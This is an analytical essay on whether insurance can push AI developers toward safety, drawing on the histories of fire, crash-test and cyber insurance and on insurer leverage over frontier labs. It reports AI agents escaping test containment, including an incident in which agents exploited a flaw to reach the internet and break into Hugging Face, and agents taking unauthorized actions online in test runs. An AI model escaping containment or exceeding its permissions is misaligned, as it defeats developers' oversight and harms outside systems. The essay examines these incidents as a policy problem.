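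Testing products has an advantage over inspecting buildings, because one improvement to a lamp or switch can protect everyone who buys it. A safer lamp also benefits the insurer of every house where it is used, so the insurers had reason to share the laboratory's cost.

UL later began charging manufacturers for its tests, which gave it a reason to please them. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a dangerous electrical product would usually hurt the people who buy it. These buyers want reliable tests, so manufacturers have a reason to pay for them. He argues that frontier AI lacks this check because many of its likely victims are not customers.

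His explanation is plausible, but buyers can't easily tell a demanding test from a lenient one. A faulty heater can also burn down a neighbor's apartment. Electrical codes, local inspectors and large retailers probably help protect the value of UL's mark, because they can insist on certified products even when a customer would choose the cheapest one.

The change in funding still affects UL's incentives. Other laboratories now compete with it for manufacturers' business, which could tempt any of them to be lenient. UL's testing business became a for-profit company in 2012 and sold shares to the public in 2024, so it now has investors who want its fees to grow. None of this shows that its tests have become less strict. A laboratory that approved dangerous products could lose the trust that manufacturers pay for. The insurers who founded UL had a further reason to be strict, because they would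 also have to pay for fires.

Weil's argument about the early laboratory is historical, and he gives no figures for fires before and after its tests. The tests' effect would be hard to measure by counting electrical fires, because far more homes got electricity while wiring, products and building codes were improving.

### Crash tests

US car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. It is best known for crash-testing new cars and publishing ratings of how well they protect the people inside. Carmakers can ignore a bad rating, but they may lose sales. The insurers therefore pay for information that gives customers more influence over car design.

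The Institute's small overlap test, introduced in 2012, is an example of this influence. In the test, the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars it tested, the Institute gave only three one of its top two ratings. Manufacturers soon began to strengthen their cars and get better results.

The test covered only the driver's side. In 2016, the Institute ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with its highest rating for driver protection. Only one protected the passenger equally well. Carmakers had little reason other than the test to make the driver's side stronger, so the difference is unusually clear evidence that ratings affect design. It also shows how narrowly a company may respond to a test. The Institute then began to rate the passenger side too.

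Better ratings also appear to mean fewer deaths. According to the Institute's analysis, drivers of cars with a good rating in its older frontal crash test are 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor rating. The Institute has an interest in showing that its ratings work, and the effect of a car's design is hard to separate from who drives it and how. Still, the comparison covers the kind of crash that the test simulates, so it is more informative than the general fall in road deaths.

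Weil points out that the Institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Customers may care less about these ratings than about their own protection, but insurers pay when their policyholders injure someone else. If ratings alone have less effect on safety features that mainly protect strangers, insurers could campaign for a law requiring those features.

### The campaign for airbags

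Car insurers used this approach with airbags. In 1981, the Reagan administration canceled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, challenged the decision in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not adequately explained why it dropped the rule. The government issued a new version the following year, and in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in new cars by the late 1990s.

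The insurers paid for lawyers and lobbying, while carmakers and their customers paid for the airbags. Airbags reduced claims for deaths and injuries but made cars more expensive to repair after a crash, so insurers gained less than they saved on those claims.

The insurers' interests matched the public's fairly well in this case. The US road safety regulator estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. But early airbags inflated forcefully enough to kill some children and small adults, and the regulator attributes almost 300 deaths to them. An insurer can campaign for a safety measure that is valuable overall and still miss a danger that appears only when millions of people use it.

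Insurers deserve only part of the credit for the lives that airbags saved, since engineers developed the technology, consumer groups also campaigned for it and public officials made it compulsory. Some carmakers might have adopted airbags without a law once customers began to ask for them. The court case is good evidence that insurers helped preserve the requirement, but it doesn't show how much sooner airbags arrived because of insurers.

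### Insurers, technology or the law?

Trout and colleagues say that the Institute's work contributed to a 90 per cent fall in US road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. This figure is a poor measure of what insurers achieved, because about three-quarters of the fall happened before they founded the Institute in 1959. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 18 in 1925 to between 5 and 6 in 1959, and then to 1.7 by 1997. The Institute did not start its modern crash ratings until 1995.

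The death rate fell by about another two-thirds after 1959, but over the same period the federal government set safety standards for cars, states passed seat belt laws and took tougher action against drunk driving, engineers built safer roads, and hospitals got better at treating injuries. The Institute supported some of these changes, which makes the insurers' effect even harder to separate from the rest. Trout and colleagues claim only that insurers contributed, which the evidence supports.

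The histories of fire and boiler insurance are good evidence of how insurers tried to prevent losses, but weaker evidence of how many losses they prevented. Nobody randomly assigned mills to join a mutual or cities to have company fire brigades, and the protected buildings differed from the rest. None of these histories offers a comparison as direct as the one between Michigan's fuel tanks and those in neighboring states.

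Insurers and governments may also have made each other's work more useful, an effect that simple comparisons miss. Governments can write a sprinkler or boiler code more easily when insurers have already found out which precautions work, and an insurer's inspections are more effective when the law makes them difficult to avoid. Asking which of the two deserves the credit can therefore be misleading. In London, by contrast, the government left firefighting to the insurers for decades, and large parts of the city had little protection.

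### What the successes had in common

Insurers were best at handling dangers that caused frequent losses. Mills burned, boilers exploded and cars crashed often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked and to recover the cost of prevention within a few years. Insurers could also learn from a single disaster, but the main effect of the Tooley Street fire on London's insurers was that they wanted to stop running a fire brigade.

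Insurers could also check the precautions fairly easily. An inspector could look at a sprinkler or find a crack in a boiler, and engineers could examine a car after a crash test. The insurer did not need to watch the factory owner or carmaker all the time, because the evidence of good or bad practice remained until an inspection.

Insurers had money at stake in all these cases, which explains both the successes and the limits of their work. London's companies protected the warehouses they insured and neglected districts where they had little to lose. The best results came when insurers could also sway people who did not share their interests. The mutuals could refuse to insure owners, crash ratings influenced car buyers, and boiler codes applied to everyone.

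AI containment has few of these advantages. Serious escapes are still too rare for an insurer to learn much from counting them, and a developer can change its test environment the day after an inspection. An insurer might learn more from counting smaller incidents, such as an agent's blocked attempts to reach an outside network. If several developers shared records of these attempts, the insurer could look for warning signs before an escape, much as boiler inspectors looked for corrosion before an explosion. But the inspectors already knew that corrosion weakened the metal, and the insurer would first have to find out which blocked attempts were a sign of danger.

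## What did cyber insurance do for security?

Cyber insurance is the closest recent test of what insurers might do for AI safety, because cyber insurers started out not knowing which warning signs mattered, as an insurer of AI developers would. Cyber insurance pays a company's costs after an attack on its computers, including damages it owes to people whose data the attackers stole. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the first significant policies to the late 1990s. The technology was new, insurers had almost no record of losses, and attackers could change their methods when a defense worked.

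Cyber insurance succeeded as a business. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) put the US market at $16.6 billion and expect AI insurance to grow similarly. But their prediction is about whether companies will be able to buy coverage, and an insurance market can grow that large without making its customers' computers harder to attack.

### What people hoped for

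Early cyber policies included some of the conditions and exclusions that insurers had used against fires. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes policies that didn't cover losses from a failure to back up files. Three policies it compares also excluded losses if the customer had not taken reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade its security. The paper predicted that insurers would observe their customers' precautions and base premiums on them, which would give companies a financial reason to spend more on security.

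The US government shared this hope. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts to find out what was slowing the market's growth. The reasoning, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, was that insurers could use their claims records to find out which security tools worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. Because they renewed policies every year, insurers could also keep up with new threats, while a government regulation might take years to pass.

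Law professor Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, conclude that cyber insurers help companies pay for attacks and avoid liability for them, but do little to strengthen security. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already questioned whether insurers reduce risk overall.

### Why it mostly didn't happen

Insurers lacked the data to tell which precautions worked. US law required companies to report breaches of personal information, but they could keep most other attacks secret and often did. Even good records went out of date as attackers adapted. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) reports on a focus group of underwriters, actuaries, claims specialists and others in the business. More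 than 20 years after the first policies, they were still discussing how insurers might build a shared dataset.

Insurers also struggled to find out how secure each customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which can miss important details. For example, a company might truthfully report that it encrypts its data, even if the encryption is badly done.

A proper inspection can cost an insurer more than it saves on a small policy. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models customers who exaggerate their security to get a discount. For information firms, it uses a median loss of $170,000 and about 1.5 incidents a year for every 100 firms, which gives an expected loss of $2,550 per firm per year. This estimate is too low, because a few enormous losses would raise the average well above the median, but it illustrates how little an inspection might save. If an inspection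 cost $10,000 (an invented figure), checking 100 applicants would cost $1 million, while checking only those who later made a claim would cost about $15,000. Checking after a claim may deter some false answers, but the insurer finds the others only after an attack, as Travelers did in its dispute over multi-factor authentication.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that competition discouraged insurers from checking applicants' security more closely. Customers and brokers wanted a quick, unintrusive application, and an insurer that asked for more could lose them to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. Like fuel tank owners in states that charged everyone the same fee, companies that improved their security often got no discount.

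Annual policies let an insurer update its requirements every year, but they also let the customer move to a competitor and take along any improvements the first insurer had paid for.

Insurers also limited their exposure to the largest attacks. Companies depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so one weakness could lead many companies to file claims at once. Many insurers therefore excluded attacks by governments and attacks on critical infrastructure, and restricted how much coverage they sold. This protected the insurers from bankruptcy but removed their financial reason to prevent the excluded attacks.

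### The lawyers who arrive after a breach

A liability insurer can save money by making its customer's responsibility for harm harder to prove. In the early years of cyber insurance, these savings could be large. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 for notifying people.

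Insurers therefore had their customers call a lawyer first. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets clients withhold confidential communications with their lawyers in a lawsuit, and a related rule protects work done to prepare for one. If the lawyer hires the technical investigators, their findings may be protected too. Insurers kept this arrangement for ransomware attacks, even though lawsuits are less common after those attacks and business disruption usually costs more.

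For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods investigated how this affects security through 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. They tried to reach the people who handle the most breaches, and interviewed lawyers from 70 per cent of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers. They didn't record the interviews, because early discussions showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or cause them to withdraw, but at least two of the researchers attended each one. They later sent every interviewee a summary of their findings and asked for corrections.

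None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Lawyers who specialized in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to discourage reports. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 per cent of cases. Several lawyers also did not want recommendations in writing. If investigators listed nine improvements and the company made only three, someone harmed by the next breach could use the list as evidence of negligence.

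Many of the lawyers said giving the advice orally was enough. The investigators disagreed, because a company's technical staff may need thousands of exact network addresses to block an attacker, and the people who heard the advice may soon leave. Both groups had something to gain from their position. Lawyers get business from controlling investigations, and some lawyers complained that investigators used their recommendations to sell more services. But several lawyers also thought oral advice was inadequate, which makes the investigators' complaint more convincing.

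Insurers almost never received written findings either. One broker said lawyers would show insurers slides about a breach but wouldn't let them photograph the slides. Insurers accepted this partly because they would have to pay if the findings helped someone sue their customer. They also worried about losing business if they insisted on written findings, and some wouldn't have known how to use a technical report. Underwriters were more interested in the reports than claims staff were, since underwriters could use them to improve prices and requirements.

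Interviews like these can't establish how common each practice is or what causes it, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. They are stronger evidence of how privilege affects investigations, because lawyers described their own methods, and investigators and insurers described the same ones. The study doesn't measure how many later attacks a written report would have prevented.

The same thing could happen after an AI agent escaped from a test. The developer's engineers would need to know exactly how it got out, but the developer's lawyers might want few people to know and nothing in writing. That secrecy could lower the insurer's expected payments while leaving the chance of another escape unchanged.

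Frontier developers may find it harder to keep their accidents private. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide it when CSIS described the dispute.

Trout, who works for AIUC, thinks that clearer liability and disclosure laws can solve this problem. He says that breach notification laws made it harder to hide incidents, so insurers and their customers put more effort into preventing harm. He gives no figures. But after California passed the first such law in 2002, people who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, which made confidentiality more valuable. State laws also don't require companies to disclose much about how a breach happened.

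A law requiring companies to disclose incidents would be more useful if it also covered their causes. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting the work of responding to an attack whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write down their advice more freely, and insurers and regulators could learn from the evidence.

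### Ransomware and multi-factor authentication

The strongest case for cyber insurance comes from what insurers did after the ransomware losses. They doubled or tripled premiums for many customers, became stricter about whom they covered, and commonly required multi-factor authentication. Trout says insurers have also agreed on requiring endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack.

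But insurers were still partly guessing. An underwriter whose company had overhauled its approach to ransomware told Schwarcz and colleagues that the change "was from my understanding and not from real data." An underwriter's experience can be a good guide, though, and insurers didn't need precise figures to see that passwords alone were weak.

Good evidence suggests that multi-factor authentication works. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts with suspicious activity on a Microsoft service. Accounts with multi-factor authentication were much more secure than those without it, even when their passwords had leaked. Dedicated apps protected accounts better than codes sent by text message. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which makes one of those apps, but they had access to far more accounts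 than most outside researchers could examine.

The study doesn't show how much insurers reduced attacks by requiring multi-factor authentication. It counted compromised accounts, while insurers pay for attacks on whole companies. If a company protects its employees' email but forgets an old server, criminals may still get in through the server. Some companies would also have adopted multi-factor authentication without an insurer's demand. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution in the 2010s with making it standard, but offers no data to separate their influence from other causes.

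Researchers could test this better with claims records, by comparing companies whose insurer introduced the requirement with similar companies whose insurer did not, as Yin and colleagues compared fuel tanks in neighboring states. However, Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often don't know which safeguards a customer had in place when it was attacked, because the lawyers supervising the investigation may not want anyone to record that information. By helping customers avoid blame, insurers have lost some of the evidence they need to learn whether their requirements work. In 2023, Schwarcz and colleagues called the evidence that cyber insurers improve security "quite limited."

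### What happened when prices fell

An insurer can demand more when customers have few alternatives. Before the ransomware losses, insurers hesitated to ask for investigators' findings for fear of losing business. By early 2022, coverage was expensive and harder to get, and some insurers were reconsidering. One had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over every report on a breach, though it wasn't yet pushing them to accept it. A foreign insurer had refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and the customer gave in.

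Cyber premiums began to fall in 2023 and were still falling in 2025, as insurers competed for customers again. The effect on security requirements seems to have depended on how much trouble each requirement caused clients. In January 2026, Trout wrote that insurers still agreed on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. But in October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff wrote that many insurers continued to use questionnaires because they didn't want to upset clients with more accurate checks.

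A likely explanation is that an insurer would win few customers by no longer requiring multi-factor authentication, because a company that has already installed it saves little by switching. But an insurer can attract customers by skipping thorough inspections, which are a nuisance every time. This is an inference from two general descriptions of the market, since neither Trout nor Schwarcz and Wolff give figures for how many insurers relaxed their requirements or stopped checking compliance.

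Falling prices can also leave insurers unprepared for the next wave of claims. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* argues that cyber insurers repeatedly charged the wrong prices, often draining their reserves. Trout says the business is profitable and its losses are well controlled. Neither gives figures, and both could be right about different years. Profits are weak evidence of better security, because insurers can also earn them by raising prices, excluding the worst losses or lowering policy limits.

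This suggests that AI insurers should introduce their most important requirements while coverage is scarce, and choose ones that cost little to maintain. Network isolation might last if a developer builds it into its systems once. A requirement for a month of outside testing before each release would be less likely to last, because the developer would save time and money every year by switching to an insurer that didn't require it.

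### How similar are AI developers?

Cyber insurers have many small customers, while an insurer of frontier developers would have a few very large ones and could more easily afford to inspect each of them. If an escape that uses up a $50 million policy has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year. A $100,000 inspection that halved the chance would reduce that by $250,000. The same inspection would cost more than it saved on an ordinary small company's cyber policy.

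An insurer with few customers has fewer incidents to learn from. At the incident rate in the 2019 model, a cyber insurer covering 10,000 information firms would see about 150 incidents a year. An insurer covering five AI developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious escape a year, would expect one every 20 years. It would have to learn from tests and minor incidents instead. If the five were of equal size, losing one would also cost the insurer a fifth of its business, so it might be reluctant to upset any of them.

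Another difference is that cyber incidents are almost always deliberate attacks, while AI can cause harm by accident. Accidents should be easier to predict because nobody is adapting to the insurer's precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this in principle, but think AI changes too quickly for it to help much outside narrow, established uses. Trout is more hopeful, except about AI systems that scheme against their creators.

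AI agents that break out of tests resemble human attackers in some ways but not others. According to CSIS, the models in the Hugging Face incident found an unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them and used it to reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. An agent can behave like an attacker just by looking for a way around an obstacle, even if it has no hostility toward its developer. But a developer can run the same agent through the same test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a criminal gang. Trout therefore thinks insurers can get useful data from AI systems more easily than the lack of past losses suggests.

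Insurers would have much less time to find effective precautions for AI than they had for cybersecurity. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to become an established line of business, whereas AI companies release new models within months. Insurers would need to find precautions that remain useful as AI changes, just as multi-factor authentication has remained useful as cyberattacks have changed.

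Expertise is also harder to get for AI than for cyber. A cyber insurer can hire one of many security firms, and Trout notes that some insurers work with cloud companies that already have much of the information the insurers need. But the people who know most about containing frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them. Some models are available only to selected users, and according to CSIS, Gallagher Re found that insurers couldn't properly evaluate frontier models because of this restricted access and because the public tests had become too easy. Schwarcz and Wolff add that AI risks are spread across many kinds of policy, so insurers have fewer chances to develop expertise in a specialized department.

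Insurers of both AI and cyber risks have reason to worry about many customers making claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could affect customers everywhere, and Trout puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at about $10 billion. CSIS argues that losses from AI could spread more widely, because a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of businesses while a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others, but this understates how similar the two risks are.

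### Was verification the missing piece?

CSIS accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism. It says cyber insurers priced risk without reducing it because they lacked shared incident records, standards an auditor could check, and tools to verify a customer's security from the inside. It wants governments to help create all three for AI so that insurers can eventually reduce risk as well as price it. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory incident reporting, but they expect AI to become safer mainly through direct regulation.

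CSIS says that cyber insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but this is hard to reconcile with its later claim that those requirements were shallow and poorly enforced. Trout gives a more favorable account, in which insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously. These accounts are easier to reconcile if insurers spread a few basic precautions and got better at spotting visible weaknesses, but still couldn't see much of what happened inside a company.

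Better verification would address the problem with questionnaires and could show whether a developer had relaxed its precautions since the policy began. Shared incident records would help the insurer decide what to check.

Verification would do less to narrow the gap between harm and liability. An insurer that knew exactly how an agent could escape might still find it cheaper to pay for a good legal defense than for better containment.

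Competition would also remain a problem. Cyber insurers kept using questionnaires even when better methods were available, partly because customers preferred questionnaires. If governments licensed skilled inspectors but left their use voluntary, an insurer that required a thorough inspection could still lose an AI developer to one that accepted a signed questionnaire.

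## How much leverage do insurers have over AI developers today?

An insurer has leverage over a developer if it can hurt the developer by raising the price of its policy or withdrawing it. In late 2026, insurers have this leverage over small companies that need a policy to win customers. They have much less over the largest frontier developers, because the policies on sale are tiny compared with those companies' revenue and the damages they could owe. Many insurers are also moving to cover less harm from AI, which would give them less reason to prevent it.

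### Permission to exclude AI

Most insurance policies that businesses hold neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage. The broker Aon estimates that it makes up more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Under silent coverage, an insurer may have to pay for harm from AI without having charged for the risk or asked for any safeguards.

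In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard policy wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The descriptions below come from Verisk, ISO's parent company, as quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

| ISO form | Harm it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
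|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or completed work |

The phrase "arising out of" is broad. According to the National Law Review, an insurer may be able to rely on it even when AI was only one of several causes.

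Some insurers have written their own exclusions. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that merely contain it. If a company's accounting software had an AI feature, Berkley could try to apply the exclusion to a dispute largely unrelated to AI. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions but wanted the option to use them later.

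CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. But a filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes their rollout so far as limited. Most policies still don't mention AI, so CSIS's description of insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States seems premature.

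Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, is trying to stop the exclusions from spreading. In October 2026, Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty," as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has reason to oppose the exclusions, but an insurer that adopted them could lose a lot of business. Another article in the National Law Review predicts that competition will lead some insurers to charge for AI risk instead of excluding it.

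An exclusion could also give a different insurer more influence, because a company whose ordinary policy no longer covered AI might turn to a specialist that asked for safeguards. Few companies seem to have done this. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, said that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies and that many had lost AI cover (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). If a company doesn't know it has lost its cover, no insurer is asking it for AI safeguards, and the loss gives it no new reason to be careful.

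### Specialist policies

CSIS lists Munich Re, Armilla, AIUC and Testudo among the specialists in AI cover, and says the highest limits in this market are $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo all have ties to Lloyd's, the London insurance market. These limits are low even for an ordinary business dispute. A solar company in Minnesota is seeking more than $110 million from Google, over twice Munich Re's highest limit, because an AI-generated search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company.

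The specialists also focus on different kinds of harm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re's public materials emphasize models whose performance declines over time, while Armilla's emphasize false statements and broader AI liability. The paper counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing names it, so it treats its results as an upper limit on the coverage available.

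The contracts can be much narrower than the marketing. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a model the customer has declared, and only for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That exclusion might apply to almost any frontier model, since Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models produce.

Some insurers already attach safety conditions to AI cover. QBE will cover fines under the European Union's AI Act only if the customer can show it complies with the Act's governance rules. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before they cover a business. These conditions mainly affect deployers, the businesses that use or resell AI systems they did not train, so they have little effect on how a frontier developer contains an agent during testing.

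### What OpenAI and Anthropic carry

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a person familiar with its policy. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»* relayed the report in Greek. The figure is unconfirmed and may have changed, but it is much larger than any one specialist insurer's limit.

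On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in the National Law Review. It also said it might be unable to get insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

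An expert on share offerings told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies routinely list a wide range of risks before they sell shares, so the warning is not a prediction that such an incident will happen. But George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, agrees that there isn't enough insurance. He says the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." He has an interest in emphasizing demand for what his company sells.

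Developers already face costs far above these limits. According to CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. That is five times OpenAI's reported cover and 30 times the largest specialist limit.

### What the premium is worth to a developer

Trout estimates that technology liability cover costs 0.3 to 3 per cent of the policy limit a year. At those rates, a $50 million policy costs $150,000 to $1.5 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and spent about $5 billion on computing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The table uses these unaudited figures to show how quickly Anthropic earned or spent the equivalent of several yearly premiums.

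| Yearly premium | How it arises | Time to earn it in revenue | Time to spend it on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.3% of a $50 million limit | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| $1.5 million | 3% of a $50 million limit | 12 minutes | 40 minutes |
| $9 million | 3% of a $300 million limit | 70 minutes | 4 hours |
| $50 million | 100% of a $50 million limit | 6.5 hours | 22 hours |

Insurers might charge a frontier developer more than 3 per cent, because its risks are larger and harder to assess, but the last row shows that this would make little difference. Even if the premium equalled the whole limit, which would make the policy pointless, Anthropic would earn the money in less than a day. The comparison also depends on Anthropic's recent growth, but even against its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion (IT Masters Mag, *IPO de Anthropic*, 2026), a $1.5 million premium would have been about one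 dollar in every 3,000.

A discount on such a small premium can't pay for much safety. The $15 million containment measure from the earlier example would halve the risk of an escape. If an insurer responded by halving a $1.5 million premium, the developer would save $750,000. To cover the full $15 million, the developer would need a $1 billion policy at the same 3 per cent rate, or a $10 billion policy at 0.3 per cent.

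A developer that doesn't meet a condition of coverage can lose the whole policy, so a condition can be more persuasive than a discount. But if the developer thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of a loss that would use up the $50 million limit, the policy would save it an average of $500,000 a year, before the premium. The developer might pay somewhat more than that to avoid an unpredictable loss, but it wouldn't buy a $15 million measure just to keep the policy.

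The same rates give an insurer more influence over a small company. A start-up with $5 million in revenue and a $5 million policy could pay $150,000 a year, or 3 per cent of its revenue. A one-third discount would save it $50,000, which might pay for a useful monitoring tool. The start-up might also lose its largest contract without the policy. As the start-up grew, the premium would matter less unless it bought much more cover.

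### Ways to do without an insurer

A developer with enough money can go uninsured. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its share offering had closed. The company sold its own shares at $83 each, raising about $92 billion before fees. It also planned to raise $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The $50 million that a specialist policy would pay is about 0.04 per cent of the combined $118 billion.

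Anthropic can't treat all that money as a reserve for damages. It has committed about $901 billion to computing and infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). A court judgment for several billion dollars could come when it needs the money for those commitments. Anthropic therefore still has a reason to want insurance, but a $50 million policy would barely help.

Wealth can also make a developer more careful without an insurer. If the developer in the earlier example could pay for all the harm from an escape, the $15 million measure would be worth buying even without insurance. This holds only for harm that the developer can afford and that a court would make it pay for, and overconfidence or competition could still lead it to spend too little on safety.

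According to Liberal.gr, OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks. A captive encourages its parent to set money aside for future claims by charging it premiums, but provides little outside scrutiny, because the parent owns it and could replace a manager who refused to cover a dangerous test. A captive that bought reinsurance would have to satisfy an outside reinsurer, which might ask about the developer's safety practices.

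OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered using investors' money to settle large claims. Investors would then bear losses that an insurer would otherwise have paid. They can have more control over a developer than an insurer has, since they may be able to replace the company's directors. But they also profit if a risky product succeeds, while an insurer usually gets only its premium, so investors may accept risks that an insurer would want the developer to avoid.

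### Influence through customers

Business customers could give insurers more influence by refusing to buy from a developer without insurance. CSIS describes such refusals as routine in business generally. Bloomberg Law advises companies to require insurance in their contracts with AI vendors, but this advice doesn't show how many companies do so.

Pressure from customers to carry more insurance should work best on a small vendor with many competitors. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year, so it could afford to lose one that insisted on more insurance. A customer that demanded billions of dollars in cover would also struggle to find another frontier developer with that much. According to CSIS, contracts often leave the customer with more of the risk, because AI vendors limit what they will pay if something goes wrong.

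The customer's own insurer may then have to pay, so it has a reason to ask about the model. Underwriters now ask for model cards (developers' descriptions of their models and how they tested them), evaluation results and procedures for human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Policies that cover only a declared model are stricter, because a customer that switches models could lose its cover.

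In theory, insurance surcharges on a developer's customers could affect the developer far more than its own premium does. Suppose insurers charged every business that used a particular model an extra $20,000 a year because its developer had poor safety practices. If all 11,900 of those large Anthropic customers faced such a surcharge, they would pay $238 million a year in total, about 160 times the $1.5 million premium for a $50 million policy. Some customers would choose another model, and the developer would have a strong reason to improve its safety practices.

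There is good evidence that insurers ask about AI, but it is still a prediction that their questions will change how developers build models. Insurers would first have to know which model each customer used, and CSIS says they can't see this. Even the customer may not know. According to a CNBC report relayed in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, Zurich North America says that companies can't always identify everything their employees use AI for. A model card is also weak evidence for setting a surcharge, because the developer writes it.

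A deployer's insurer cares mainly about harm the deployer might be liable for, such as a chatbot's false promise or a leak of customer data. It could encourage developers to make more reliable products. But if an unreleased agent escaped from a developer's test and damaged a stranger's systems, the deployer's insurer would not have to pay, so it has little reason to charge deployers less for using models from developers with better containment.

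### Reassuring investors and executives

Insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure investors and regulators, according to Hindustan Times. Before agreeing to cover a system, the insurer often runs simulations to estimate its error rate. Even a small policy then shows that an outside company has examined the system and is willing to risk money on it.

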